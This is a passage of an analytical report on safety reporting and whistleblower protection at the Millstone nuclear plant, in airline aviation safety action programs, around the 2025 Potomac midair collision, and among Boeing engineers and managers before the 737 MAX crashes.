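Oversight seems to have made more difference to what the company did next. Under the old program, reviews found the same faults for five years, but little changed. In the valve case, the company reversed its decision and set up the review board within months. Callan took this as evidence that managers had become willing to admit mistakes. That may be too generous, since the managers had to convince an overseer who was writing to the NRC, but the two workers benefited either way.

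The formal consequences came much more slowly. In January 1999, about 18 months after the events, the NRC had not finished its enforcement action over the valve group. Travers expected the agency to finish only after the commissioners had considered whether to close the order. Their own agency would therefore not yet have ruled on the most serious recent case when they had to judge whether the company had stopped retaliating.

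### What the measurements showed

The company set four criteria for restart, covering both the willingness of staff to speak and what happened when they did:

- employees are willing to raise concerns
- managers evaluate, prioritize and resolve them effectively
- the concerns program deals effectively with issues that staff could not settle elsewhere
- line management finds and repairs the parts of the organization where people are reluctant to speak

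Little Harbor graded the company against these criteria and against 12 features of a strong safety culture, using a color scale from red through three shades of yellow to green. Red or the lowest yellow meant the company was not ready. The firm relied heavily on structured interviews with a cross-section of every department, speaking with 239 people in June and July 1997 and 298 in February 1998. In April 1998 it found all four criteria acceptable for restart.

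By then Little Harbor had made about 111 recommendations. It was fully satisfied with the company's response to 43 of them, wanted to monitor the results of another 24, and was still evaluating 40. The remaining four were too recent to have a response. "Acceptable for restart" therefore meant good enough to proceed under continued supervision.

The counts of concerns and allegations in Callan's paper point to growing trust in the company's own channel.

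| | 1996 | 1997 | January and February 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns raised with the company's program | 96 | 199 | 47 |
| Allegations to the NRC | 71 | 74 | 10 |
| Internal concerns per NRC allegation | 1.4 | 2.7 | 4.7 |

Millstone's internal figures suggested improvement in 1997, although the NRC's figures for 1996 and 1997 did not. Internal concerns doubled in 1997, and the company substantiated 55% of them, the same share as in 1996, so the additional concerns seem to have been about as well founded as the earlier ones. Millstone still had more allegations to the NRC that year than any other US nuclear site, but in the second half of 1998 they fell to fewer than one a month.

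The company's surveys were also encouraging. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's meeting in January 1999, Carlin reported that 89% of those surveyed said they would take a concern to their managers and that 96% thought their immediate supervisor was interested in hearing safety concerns. About 83% of those who had used the concerns program said they would use it again. The average age of concerns under investigation had fallen from more than 50 days in the first half of 1998 to fewer than 32 in the second.

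These figures should be treated with some caution because the company collected most of them. Its employees also had a stake in the answers, since the plant's future and their jobs depended on restarting. The company reported that the number of "focus areas", groups where the work environment was in trouble, fell from 33 in mid-1997 to nine in March 1998. But it had stopped listing groups whose problems were caught early, and NRC staff concluded that the number might no longer be a useful measure.

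Jackson noticed that requests for confidentiality had risen in late 1998, although the company was reporting that people felt free to speak. Carlin attributed the rise to personal grievances over a reorganization that was cutting the number of managers from about 126 to 58. A colleague added that fewer people were reporting anonymously and more were asking for confidentiality, which suggested that they trusted the office with their names. Both explanations are plausible. Jackson told them to keep watching the trend.

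Jackson was harder on her own staff. When she asked whether they had questioned employees independently, they said they had talked to some, but not enough to support a statistical conclusion. They had left the systematic interviews to Little Harbor, which made sense while the firm was working under the order. But the staff now wanted to end that arrangement, and Jackson told them they would have to inspect the work environment as rigorously as they inspected engineering.

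### The case against closing the order

The commissioners authorized Unit 3 to restart in June 1998, on condition that Little Harbor stayed, and the reactor started up in July. Six months later the NRC's staff recommended closing the order. Little Harbor's president, John Beck, agreed, saying that the firm had once proposed to leave when its presence no longer made a difference, and that this point had come. A group of Millstone employees told the commissioners that workers at the plant now trusted their managers.

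Many local residents disagreed at a public meeting in Waterford in December 1998. They argued that the company was about to enter its most stressful period since the shutdown, with the reorganization, the restart of Unit 2 and a refueling of Unit 3 all due within months. Some wanted the NRC to suspend the order instead of closing it, so that the agency could bring the overseer back more easily. An NRC lawyer later told the commissioners that closing the order would not prevent them from issuing another.

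John Markowicz, vice chairman of Connecticut's Nuclear Energy Advisory Council, made the most developed case to the commissioners for keeping Little Harbor involved. He accepted that it no longer needed to be at Millstone full-time, but wanted it to remain on call under the order until the reorganization was complete and Unit 2 had restarted. The NRC's inspector general had just issued a report on how the agency's staff had handled harassment complaints at Millstone, and the report had badly damaged local trust in the NRC. Markowicz argued that employees who were still reluctant to use the company's program might now avoid the regulator too, which would leave Little Harbor as the only outsider they trusted.

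If Markowicz was right, allegations to the NRC may have fallen partly because some employees no longer trusted the agency enough to call it. At a January meeting, an employee had stood up with managers in the room and complained about the concerns program. Markowicz was less convincing when he called this an alarm bell, because it could equally have been a sign that people at Millstone were no longer afraid to criticize the company openly.

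The staff replied that the NRC should rebuild its own credibility, but that this need was not a strong reason to keep Little Harbor under the order. They also planned more inspections than an ordinary plant would get. Even Travers wrote that the programs had "still some fragility".

In practice the two sides were not far apart, since the company intended to keep using Little Harbor anyway. They disagreed about who could end the firm's oversight, which only the NRC could do under the order but the company could do under a private contract. Markowicz's proposal would have cost little and left that decision with the NRC for a few more months, when the company might have been tempted to dismiss the firm.

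### Which remedy did the work?

The commissioners closed the order in 1999, and Unit 2 returned to service that spring. In September the operator pleaded guilty to federal felonies, including false statements to the NRC about the training of reactor operators. Dominion bought Millstone in 2001. Because the owner and managers had changed, the plant's later record is weak evidence of how well the repair of 1996 to 1999 lasted. The detailed evidence covers only about six months of Unit 3's operation after the restart.

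It is also hard to say which remedy mattered most. Within about two years Millstone got new senior managers, a concerns office several times larger, an employee panel, a review board, compulsory training for supervisors, an outside overseer and a special NRC office to supervise the recovery. There is no similar plant that made none or only some of these changes to compare it with. Little Harbor remarked on the extraordinary resources the company was devoting to the work environment, and a plant in normal operation would probably not spend as much.

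The company had correct diagnoses from 1991 onward but did little with them. It acted thoroughly only after the NRC had made restart depend on action and had sent someone to check. This sequence suggests that the company did little earlier because managers faced no consequences for ignoring the findings. The change of senior management in late 1996 could also explain the later action, but the shutdown and pressure from the NRC probably contributed to that change.

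Few regulators have such leverage. The reactors were already shut down for technical reasons, so the NRC only had to withhold permission to restart them, rather than close a working plant because its employees were afraid. The company bore the cost of each month's delay. Saint Lucie, by contrast, kept running in 2024 despite its chilled work environment.

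## Reporting without punishment: aviation safety action programs

At Millstone, the NRC wanted managers to stop punishing employees who reported other people's failings. In aviation, however, the person who knows most about a dangerous moment in flight is often the pilot who caused it. A law against retaliation does little to protect that pilot, since the FAA can lawfully fine pilots or suspend their licenses for breaking its rules. To learn about errors that nobody else saw, airlines and the FAA have had to give up some of their power to punish.

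### Why NASA holds the reports

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to go. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for passing the warning to TWA's pilots.

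In 1975 the FAA set up a reporting program and promised limited immunity to those who reported. Pilots distrusted it because the agency receiving their admissions also wrote the rules, investigated violations and suspended licenses. The FAA then signed an agreement with NASA, which knew aviation well but had no power over pilots, and in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA provides most of the funding, but NASA runs the system and sets its policies in consultation with the FAA and the aviation community, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009).

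A report reaches NASA with the pilot's name on a detachable strip. An analyst reads it and may telephone the pilot with questions. NASA then date-stamps the strip, returns it to the pilot, and removes other identifying details before adding the report to a public, searchable database. The report is confidential at first but becomes anonymous, so NASA later has no name to give to anyone who demands one. If the report describes a hazard, analysts can alert the FAA.

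The pilot's protection is limited. An FAA rule bars the agency from using these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of the violation another way, it can still put a finding on the pilot's record. It waives the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot can prove with the stamped strip that they reported it within ten days, and the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the past five years. The airline can still discipline the pilot, and NASA can't make an airline retrain anyone or rewrite a checklist.

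### An agreement with the employer

In an aviation safety action program (ASAP), the employer is also a party to the agreement. By January 2009, 73 airlines had signed 172 of these agreements. Pilots were covered by 66 of them, and the rest covered dispatchers, mechanics, flight attendants and a few other groups.

The FAA sets out the rules in *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), Advisory Circular 120-66C, which it still listed on its policy page in April 2026. In January 2026 the agency began letting a corporation cover several of its companies with one agreement, and it plans to add those terms to the circular, according to the FAA's *N 8900.765* (2026). The circular doesn't have the force of law, but the FAA refuses any agreement that departs from it.

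The event review committee (ERC), with one member each from the airline, the FAA and usually a union, decides by consensus whether to accept a report and what corrective action to recommend. Members don't have to think a decision is the best one, but each must find it acceptable for safety. The FAA warns that the program will fail if the parties don't let their representatives use their own judgment. If the members can't agree about a report that involves an apparent violation, the FAA's member decides whether to accept it.

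The committee excludes reports of reckless or intentional violations, with a narrow exception for pilots who knowingly break a rule to deal with an emergency in flight. It also excludes reports of events outside the reporter's job, and of anything that appears to involve what the FAA calls the "Big Five": crime, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol or deliberate falsification. It may exclude a repeat of an error that it has already tried to correct in the same person.

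| Committee's decision | What the FAA may do | What the airline may do with the report |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the report | Take no action against the reporter | Correct, but not discipline |
| Excludes it, but not for the Big Five | Investigate from the basic facts, such as the flight number and the apparent violation | Not use it for discipline |
| Excludes it for the Big Five | Use the whole report as evidence and refer it to the police | Use it for discipline |

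In all three cases, the airline can still discipline the employee over information that it obtained independently.

Congress strengthened the reporter's position in section 320 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018, which presumes that a voluntary report qualifies for the program. The reporter doesn't have to prove that the report qualifies, and a committee member who wants to exclude it needs a reason. Until the committee has reviewed a report, anyone who circulates it inside the company must attach a warning that the committee may reject it. The presumption doesn't change who makes the final decision, and a rejected report loses both the immunity and its protection from public disclosure.

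### One altitude error, from report to closure

Suppose a controller clears an airliner to climb to 10,000 feet. The captain sets 11,000 by mistake, and the first officer doesn't notice. At 10,600 feet the controller asks the pilots what altitude they are climbing to, and they descend. No other aircraft is near.

1. The captain files an ASAP report that evening, describing the mistake and adding that he was answering a call from the cabin when he set the altitude.
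2. The airline's ASAP manager logs the report and sends it to the committee, with his name removed if the committee works that way. The FAA's member may skip meetings about harmless events but has to take part here, because the captain has apparently broken a rule.
3. The first officer has not filed. The committee can offer her the chance, and her report then gets the same treatment as his. If she lets the deadline pass, the FAA's member refers her part in the event for investigation.
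4. The committee interviews the captain and checks the grounds for exclusion. The controller has also reported the event, so the captain's account is not the only evidence. If he had filed a month late, after hearing that the FAA was asking questions, the committee would have to decide whether accepting his report was still in the interest of safety. If nobody else had known of the error, his would be what the FAA calls a sole-source report, and lateness would not count against him.
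5. The airline's member thinks that taking the call was reckless, and the other two disagree. Since the three have no consensus, the FAA's member decides, and she accepts the report.
6. The committee asks the captain to spend an hour with an instructor on setting and cross-checking altitudes. This should not appear in his official training record or personnel file. If he refused, the committee would exclude his report and the FAA's member would refer the event for investigation.
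7. The committee finds five similar reports from the past year and recommends that cabin crew stop calling the cockpit below a certain height. The head of flight operations can adopt the recommendation, change it or turn it down. The ASAP manager records the answer and, if it is no, the reason.
8. The committee writes to the captain to close the report, and the FAA takes no action against him. At its annual review the committee checks whether the errors have become rarer.

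The captain has received an hour of training instead of a possible suspension. In return, the airline has learned about the call from the cabin, which the radar could not have shown.

### The case for not punishing

Supporters of such programs argue that most errors are unintended, so fines do little to prevent them. Pilots rarely choose to set the wrong altitude, and they already have good reason to avoid a collision. One objection is that some violations are deliberate, and that the threat of a penalty may make people more careful. ASAPs partly address this by excluding reckless and intentional conduct.

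It is hard to define which conduct these programs exclude. In 2009 the standard for exclusion was "intentional disregard for safety", and the FAA gave only two examples. In one, a first officer falsely claimed to have checked the plane before a flight, without looking at the top of the wing for ice. In the other, a mechanic knowingly used an unauthorized lubricant to avoid a delay. In each of three years of FAA reviews, a few of the committees surveyed said they had trouble interpreting the standard.

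The 2020 circular is clearer, defining reckless conduct as "gross disregard for, or deliberate indifference to" safety, and intentional conduct as knowingly breaking a rule. But the second definition is broad. A mechanic who knowingly skips a required step every night because the manual is impractical gets no protection, although his report might reveal a bad manual. An ASAP is therefore better at uncovering unintended errors than habitual shortcuts, even though the gradual acceptance of departures from the rules was central to the loss of Challenger.

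The argument's next premise is that fear makes people hide their errors. Suppose an airline's pilots make 100 altitude errors a year and controllers notice 20 of them. Punishment can apply to at most those 20 errors, and it gives pilots a reason to keep quiet about the other 80.

This does not explain why anyone should forgive the 20 whose errors were known anyway. The FAA's best answer is that radar shows what happened but not why, and people explain themselves more honestly when they have less to lose. That is convincing for small deviations, which nobody would otherwise investigate closely. It is much less convincing for accidents, because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, sends investigators within hours.

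Finally, the argument assumes that the information is worth more than the penalty. The penalty is often small, so the information doesn't have to be worth much. But an airline that forgives an error and then changes nothing has given up the penalty for very little. The DOT Office of Inspector General found one airline that had received 310 reports in a quarter and listed three safety improvements. Some problems, such as altitude errors and missed checklist items, kept appearing in quarterly summaries.

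### El Paso and the charge of amnesty

On January 16, 2006, two airline pilots in El Paso, Texas, were running an engine at high power at the gate while a contract mechanic looked for an oil leak. The mechanic was killed. Within 24 hours, the pilots asked the committee that ran their airline's aviation safety action program (ASAP) to accept the accident into the program, and it did. The committee rejected a similar request from the other mechanics involved.

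An FAA inspector complained to the Transportation Department's inspector general. He believed that the pilots had intentionally disregarded safety, and he questioned whether the FAA should close a case involving a death with only minor action against individuals. The committee had found no intentional disregard. The FAA's member of the committee had once flown for the same airline. The airline's and union's members had seen the report immediately, but he received it only at the committee's meeting a week after the accident. He later gave both of them a copy of the inspector's confidential complaint.

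Each pilot still received a letter of warning for careless operation, and FAA investigators recommended a $55,000 penalty against the airline. The NTSB's findings suggest that the pilots were not responsible for much of the problem. The contributing factors it listed included the airline's poor training of contract mechanics and the airport's failure to circulate a ban on running engines above idle near the terminal.

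Even so, the case reflected poorly on the program. The committee protected two employees after a death that investigators would have examined anyway, and the regulator's representative appeared to favor his former employer. The inspector general recommended excluding accidents from ASAPs, as NASA does from its own system. The FAA replied that employees might be more candid in an ASAP report than in an interview, and that a committee could recommend corrections long before the NTSB finished its investigation. The inspector general rejected this, saying that aviation professionals know they must be honest with a federal investigator. The FAA's 2020 list of exclusions still does not mention accidents.

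The inspector general's wider charge was that some pilots, airlines and FAA staff treated the ASAP as an amnesty under which any corrective action was inappropriate. The survey evidence for this was thin. The FAA had asked only a few pilot committees whether outsiders saw the process as a "get out of jail free" giveaway, and five of 10 answered yes for 2005, two of 12 for 2006 and one of four for 2007. More worryingly, the FAA found in interviews that many committee members were reluctant to recommend any correction when the report was the only source of information about an event, because they feared people would stop reporting.

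The inspector general did not want the FAA to go back to relying mainly on fines, but he asked it to make clear that reporters could still face administrative action, such as a warning notice, and corrective action from their employer. The FAA agreed, but in October 2015 it stopped taking administrative action over accepted reports. Corrective action is now the main difference between an accepted report and an amnesty, so that difference depends largely on whether committees are willing to impose it.

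### Why pilots left at four airlines

Many pilots thought aviation safety action programs were too harsh. Delta's pilots withdrew from theirs in December 2006. By May 2009, pilots at Comair, US Airways and American Airlines had also ended theirs because of disagreements over what happened to people who filed reports.

At Delta, the dispute was over extra check rides that the airline gave to some pilots who had filed reports. In a check ride, an instructor tests a pilot, often in a flight simulator. According to Delta's managers, the union thought the airline should take no action toward pilots who had reported, not even interview them. The airline could reasonably want to know whether a pilot who had made a serious error was safe to fly. But a pilot can fail a check ride, and the Air Line Pilots Association told the inspector general that many pilots saw any extra training or testing as punishment.

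At American, the airline and the union could not agree on how far to limit discipline when the airline had learned of an event independently. This exception matters because airlines often have other sources, such as controllers' reports of deviations and onboard recordings of the aircraft's movements. A pilot deciding whether to file a report can't be sure what else the company knows or will find out.

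Delta's pilots returned in January 2009 at the FAA's urging. US Airways had a new agreement by that May, and American was working on one. Neither dispute led to a general rule in the pilots' favor. Under the 2020 circular, committees may still require retraining, and airlines may still discipline people based on independent evidence. But the circular keeps corrective action out of personnel files, and the union's committee member has a say in that action.

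Pilots at Delta and American left their programs because they thought the promise not to punish was unreliable. Confidentiality doesn't seem to have been the problem at either airline. The pilots could leave as a group because any party can withdraw at any time, and reports already in progress stay protected. When a union withdraws, the company and the regulator have to notice that its members no longer trust the channel. Staff without a union can only stop reporting one by one, which managers may mistake for an improvement in safety.

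### Counting reports

It is hard to show that ASAPs have made flying safer, because the confidentiality that makes pilots willing to report also makes it difficult for outsiders to check whether reporting works. The inspector general wanted to examine the reports but could not see them because they were strictly confidential, and the FAA had no national collection of them. The FAA's quarterly summaries typically gave the number of reports but not their subjects.

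The inspector general took repeated reports of the same problem as a sign that a program was ineffective. That may have been right, but pilots at any airline will presumably keep making some altitude errors, and a steady number of reports could also mean that pilots were making fewer errors and reporting a larger share of them. A more useful test would compare errors per flight, measured from aircraft recorders, before and after a correction. Some committees may have been able to do this, since most of those surveyed had a process for judging whether their corrections worked.

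Delta's two years without a program are of little use as a natural experiment, because fatal airline accidents are so rare that one airline's record over that period could hardly reveal a difference.

The FAA has made more progress in pooling the data. It sponsors the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program, in which a contractor removes the names of airlines and combines their ASAP reports with flight and radar data. Participation grew from 42 organizations in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). A larger pool should make it easier to spot a danger that no single airline sees often, but the program did not identify the danger in time to prevent the January 2025 collision over the Potomac.

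### Washington, January 29, 2025

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a PSA Airlines regional jet collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was flying along Route 4, which follows the east bank of the Potomac River, and the jet was about to land on runway 33. A helicopter at 200 feet over the shoreline would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach to that runway, and the gap would be even smaller farther out over the river.

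Evidence of this danger had accumulated for years. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) gives an average of more than 18 reports a year of close calls between airplanes and helicopters near the airport. People had also reported several of the problems that later contributed to the accident, including helicopters flying too high and controllers handling combined positions. Investigators learned more from radar data, which showed that between January 2018 and February 2025, airplanes and helicopters on Route 4 or a connecting route came within 1,000 feet of each other 4,067 times, and within 500 feet 348 times.

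Counts of close encounters varied widely. Soon after the accident, Michigan Public (2025) reported an NTSB figure of 15,214 "close-proximity events" in a little over three years, 85 of them very close. Price later noted that the early estimates conflicted with subsequent ones, and that the FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter. The exact number is therefore uncertain, but every count indicated a real risk.

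The ASAP contributed little to this picture. PSA had a program with the usual committee, but its pilots seldom used it to report traffic conflicts. PSA required a report only when a jet's collision-avoidance system issued an instruction to climb or descend, which it does not do below 900 feet, so reporting below that height was up to the pilot. Investigators interviewed four PSA pilots based in Washington, and two did not know that the helicopter routes existed. Those two could have reported a helicopter that came too close, but could hardly have reported that its route was badly placed.

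Three Army pilots from the helicopter's battalion told investigators they had assumed that the published altitudes kept them clear of airliners. The Army had no record of a near miss in the area and did not monitor its helicopters' flight data for safety. The controllers' union had agreements to share reports with 35 airlines but none with a military operator. PSA, its pilots' union and the controllers' union all said their safety data had not alerted them before the accident to a raised risk of collision between airplanes and helicopters at the airport.

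The FAA had more of the data than anyone else, but Price, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, said it mostly reviewed close encounters one at a time to see whether somebody had broken a rule. "The pattern was missed," she said. The FAA had also spent years persuading airlines not to punish people for reporting, yet Price told the NTSB's board that staff in the agency's own air traffic branch feared retaliation and that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad".

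Controllers had a voluntary program much like an ASAP. Bryan Lehman, who managed the radar facility for the Washington area, called it "obsolete" and "ineffective" at an NTSB hearing and complained that it reduced individual accountability, according to the trade publication The Air Current. He offered no specifics, and the accountability complaint repeats the amnesty charge. If Price was right about the fear of retaliation, controllers needed more protection.

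But some warnings did reach the FAA. After an airliner came within 200 feet of a helicopter and had to abort its landing, a working group formed at the airport's control tower and recommended moving or removing Route 4. The FAA did neither, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. Lehman had asked in 2022 and 2023 for a lower arrival rate, and the FAA had refused. An FAA order also required annual reviews of the helicopter chart, but the agency could not produce evidence that anyone had done them.

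In *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the NTSB put these failures at the center of its probable cause finding. It blamed the FAA for placing the route so close to a runway approach, for not regularly reviewing its routes and data, and for not acting on recommendations. It also faulted the helicopter crew, the control tower and the Army, and named poor data sharing as a contributing factor. The FAA removed the dangerous stretch of Route 4 from its charts on March 14, 2025, about six weeks after the collision.

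The pattern looks more obvious in hindsight than it was at the time. The airport handled more than 940,000 commercial flights in the roughly three years before the accident, and 18 reports a year are easy to overlook among so many. Other airports may have had similar figures and no accident. The failure to act on the working group's advice is harder to excuse, because its members had identified the specific route and proposed a remedy before the accident.

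The NTSB recommended that the FAA define "close encounter" and publish a database of these events so that people outside the agency could also look for patterns. It called for an independent review of safety culture in the air traffic branch and asked the Army to find out what kept its pilots from using reporting systems.

### Errors and decisions

An aviation safety action program (ASAP) works by offering leniency to people who report their own mistakes, such as a pilot who has set the wrong altitude. It has much less to offer members of a working group who think their agency has put a helicopter route in the wrong place. They want the route moved, and they have broken no rule for which the FAA could waive a penalty.

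The committee is also designed to handle individual events. It can establish what happened on a flight because its members understand flying and the facts are usually limited. It can press the reporter to take corrective action, since he loses the program's protection if he refuses, but it has no similar leverage over the company. In the FAA's surveys for 2005 and 2006, pilot committees reported in eight of 22 responses that an airline had failed to carry out some of their recommendations, although none reported this in the four responses for 2007. Some of those refusals may have been sensible, but the committees had no way to appeal them.

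The representatives would also find it harder to stay independent if the complaint concerned an executive. A manager on the committee can fairly judge a captain's error, but he would have much more difficulty judging a decision by the person who sets his pay. The FAA's member has authority over rule violations, but not over unwise business decisions that are lawful. These problems also limit confidential reporting at manufacturers, where an engineer's concern may be about a design that management has already approved.

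## Pressure on engineers at Boeing before and after the 737 MAX crashes

Some Boeing engineers decided on behalf of the FAA whether a new aircraft met the safety rules. They were among the people best placed to question it, because they saw problems early and could refuse to sign. But they worked for Boeing, which wanted their approval, and their doubts did not always reach the FAA.

This arrangement came under scrutiny after two crashes of the 737 MAX. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the sea off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing all 346 people on the two planes. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the fullest account of what Boeing's staff had said before the crashes. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and they judge Boeing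 harshly. But they had an estimated 600,000 pages of records, and many of the emails they quote are clear without commentary.

### Working for Boeing and for the FAA

The FAA does not have enough staff to check every drawing and test of a new airliner, and the law lets it delegate much of the work. Boeing has held an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) since 2009, according to Aviation News Online's *FAA panel condemns Boeing safety culture*. Under an ODA, a unit of the company's own employees carries out certification tasks for the FAA.

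Undue pressure is anything the employer does that pushes a member of this unit toward a finding that their own judgment does not support. It can be much milder than a threat. Suppose a member thinks an engineer should repeat a three-week test of a fuel pump. The member's manager, who will set her pay next month, mentions that an airline is waiting for the plane. She knows he wants her to approve the pump, even though he has not told her to.

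Delegating FAA certification work to Boeing employees has advantages. They know the company's aircraft better than outsiders do, and someone in the design office can object before the company has spent much money on a mistake. But these advantages depend on the employees being willing to oppose their employer, and before the MAX entered service, FAA investigators had found some representing Boeing's interests when they should have been representing the FAA's. In a settlement that took effect in January 2016, Boeing paid $12 million and accepted the risk of another $24 million in penalties. It also agreed that the two most senior people in its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the unit that does this work, would stop advocating for the company.

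The committee also found several cases in which members of the unit had raised a safety question with colleagues at Boeing but had not told the FAA, because no rule required them to.

### How MCAS brought down two planes

The MAX's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions close to a stall, when the wings lose lift, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail. It acted when a sensor showed too high an angle of attack (AOA), the angle between the nose and the oncoming air. Each plane had two AOA sensors, but MCAS read only one of them on any one flight. On both flights that crashed, that sensor falsely showed a high angle, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down as the pilots fought to raise it. It did so more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight.

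Boeing had already built a version of MCAS with more safeguards for an Air Force tanker. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and let pilots stop it by pulling back on the stick. In March 2016, Boeing extended the MAX's version to lower speeds and raised the maximum movement of the stabilizer from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Hours after senior managers approved the change, the company asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the flight crew's manual, and the FAA agreed.

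### Warnings about the fatal flaw

The committee found that Boeing's engineers had asked about both parts of the problem, the single sensor and the repeated activation, before the FAA certified the plane in March 2017.

| Date | Who raised it | Concern | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1, 2012 | An engineer, to two test pilots | In a simulator, one pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation and found the result "catastrophic". Should Boeing classify the failure that way? | Boeing did not rate the failure severe enough to need a second sensor |
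| December 17, 2015 | An engineer who was also an ODA member, by internal email | "Are we vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures"? | Colleagues dismissed the concern |
| June 2016, after a test flight on June 13 | The same engineer, to colleagues | MCAS was working against the pilot and making the plane oscillate | A test pilot logged the problem for tracking |
| June 15, 2016 | An engineer, to several colleagues | What would happen if the sensor's data were faulty? | A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down at once, which was wrong |
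| June 16, 2016 | Another engineer, to colleagues | Further questions about the problem on the test flight | A colleague doubted it was a safety matter, though a pilot "could fight the MCAS input" |

On June 22, 2016, Boeing held a meeting to settle these questions. According to the minutes, other systems would also react to a false sensor reading, and the effect of MCAS would be small in comparison. The participants saw no need to redesign MCAS for that case, or to do more flight tests after the minor changes they had agreed on.

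Whether MCAS needed a second sensor depended on how dangerous a false activation would be. Boeing assumed that pilots would take it for a runaway stabilizer, a familiar fault, and deal with it within four seconds, in which case the plane would survive. But if they took 10 seconds, as one pilot had in 2012, they could lose the plane. Under FAA guidance, the failure of one part should never be able to cause a catastrophe, so relying on a single sensor was acceptable only if pilots would react quickly enough.

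Boeing told the committee that a group of technical experts and pilots had considered repeated activation caused by a faulty sensor and concluded that a crew could manage it with well-understood techniques. But the NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the many simultaneous alarms that a failed sensor sets off, which make the fault harder to recognize. A review by several countries' aviation authorities found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on how fast pilots react.

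In hindsight, the emails look more decisive than they were. In 2012 a second test pilot, helped by good teamwork, responded in about four seconds.

The committee's account of these exchanges contains no threats. The engineers asked their questions openly and their colleagues gave them wrong answers, so a confidential hotline would have added little. As with the shuttle's O-rings, a review by people who had not already accepted the design might have done more. The questions also seem not to have reached anyone senior enough. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that when he approved MCAS he had not known that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

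The engineer who asked about the single sensor had a connection to the FAA as a member of the ODA unit, but had no duty to report the question to the agency. A rule that members must report unresolved safety questions would have brought this one to the FAA 15 months before certification. Whether the FAA would have acted is uncertain. Even after the Lion Air crash, a draft FAA review concluded that Boeing had given the agency incomplete information about MCAS but had not broken any rules.

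### Curtis Ewbank and the rejected airspeed safeguard

Another engineer campaigned for the MAX to have a different safety feature, synthetic airspeed, which Boeing's 787 already had. The committee does not name him, but newspapers identified him as Curtis Ewbank.

An airliner normally measures its speed with small tubes that sense air pressure. Synthetic airspeed calculates the speed from other data, including satellite positioning and the angle of attack, so pilots still have an estimate if the tubes fail. Because the calculation uses the angle of attack, a sudden loss of synthetic airspeed can also alert pilots to a bad angle-of-attack sensor.

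In February 2013 one of Boeing's technical pilots warned colleagues that making synthetic airspeed standard would probably jeopardize the MAX program's goal of sparing pilots who already flew the older 737 from simulator training, which would have cost airlines money. In March 2014 an internal Boeing document nevertheless recommended synthetic airspeed for both the older 737 and the MAX, as one of eight proposals for preventing accidents in which pilots lose control. Such accidents and events on Boeing aircraft had killed 1,493 people on board between 2002 and 2011.

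Ewbank later filed an internal complaint, which newspapers reported in October 2019. According to the complaint, managers had heard the proposal three times and rejected it because of its cost and its possible effect on training. He also wrote that he feared retaliation despite official assurances. In a letter to a Senate committee in June 2020, he recalled a manager telling him in 2015, "People have to die before Boeing will change things."

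Keith Leverkuhn, who had run the MAX program, told the House committee's staff that he had not known of the proposal until the press reported it. He said Boeing put every proposed change through a very detailed process and rejected some because of schedule, cost or "functionality that wasn't required". This is a reasonable account of how companies design complex machines, since no aircraft can have every safety feature an engineer wants, but the 2013 email shows that training costs counted against this feature from the start.

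Ewbank was not warning about MCAS. The committee thought synthetic airspeed might have given the Lion Air crew another clue that a sensor had failed, but the Ethiopian Airlines crew identified the problem correctly without it and still could not save the plane.

### Ed Pierson and the Renton factory

Ed Pierson's warnings concerned how Boeing built the MAX. He was a retired Navy captain and a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing was raising production from 47 planes a month to 52. He took his concerns up the company level by level:

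- On June 9, 2018, he emailed Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 program. Pierson wrote that the workforce was exhausted, that schedule pressure was leading people to bypass procedures, and that 38 unfinished planes were standing outside the factory. He recommended stopping the line for a while. Campbell answered the next morning that quality came before schedule.
- On July 18 they met. Pierson said that the military would stop an operation with these problems. By his account, Campbell replied that the military was "not a profit-making organization". Campbell wrote afterwards that he was already acting on the concerns, without naming any measures.
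- On December 19, four months after taking early retirement and seven weeks after the Lion Air crash, Pierson wrote to Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive. A company lawyer called him in January.
- On February 7, 2019, he sent that lawyer and Boeing's general counsel a detailed email about the factory.
- On February 19 he wrote to every member of the board of directors, and on March 12, two days after the second crash, he wrote to them again. He says that none of them replied.

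Muilenburg later told the committee that Boeing had examined each stage of production, added some quality checks and reported back to Pierson. Pierson denies receiving any such report. Muilenburg also acknowledged that Boeing had not slowed the line in response to the 2018 warnings. The Seattle Times reported that the factory was about 31,000 tasks behind schedule by early September 2018.

The committee found no evidence that the factory's problems contributed to either crash, and Pierson did not know about the flaws in MCAS, so it would be wrong to say he foresaw the accidents. His warnings still deserved a better answer, because overtired workers can leave defects that take years to cause harm, and his proposal was specific enough for Boeing to accept or reject with reasons.

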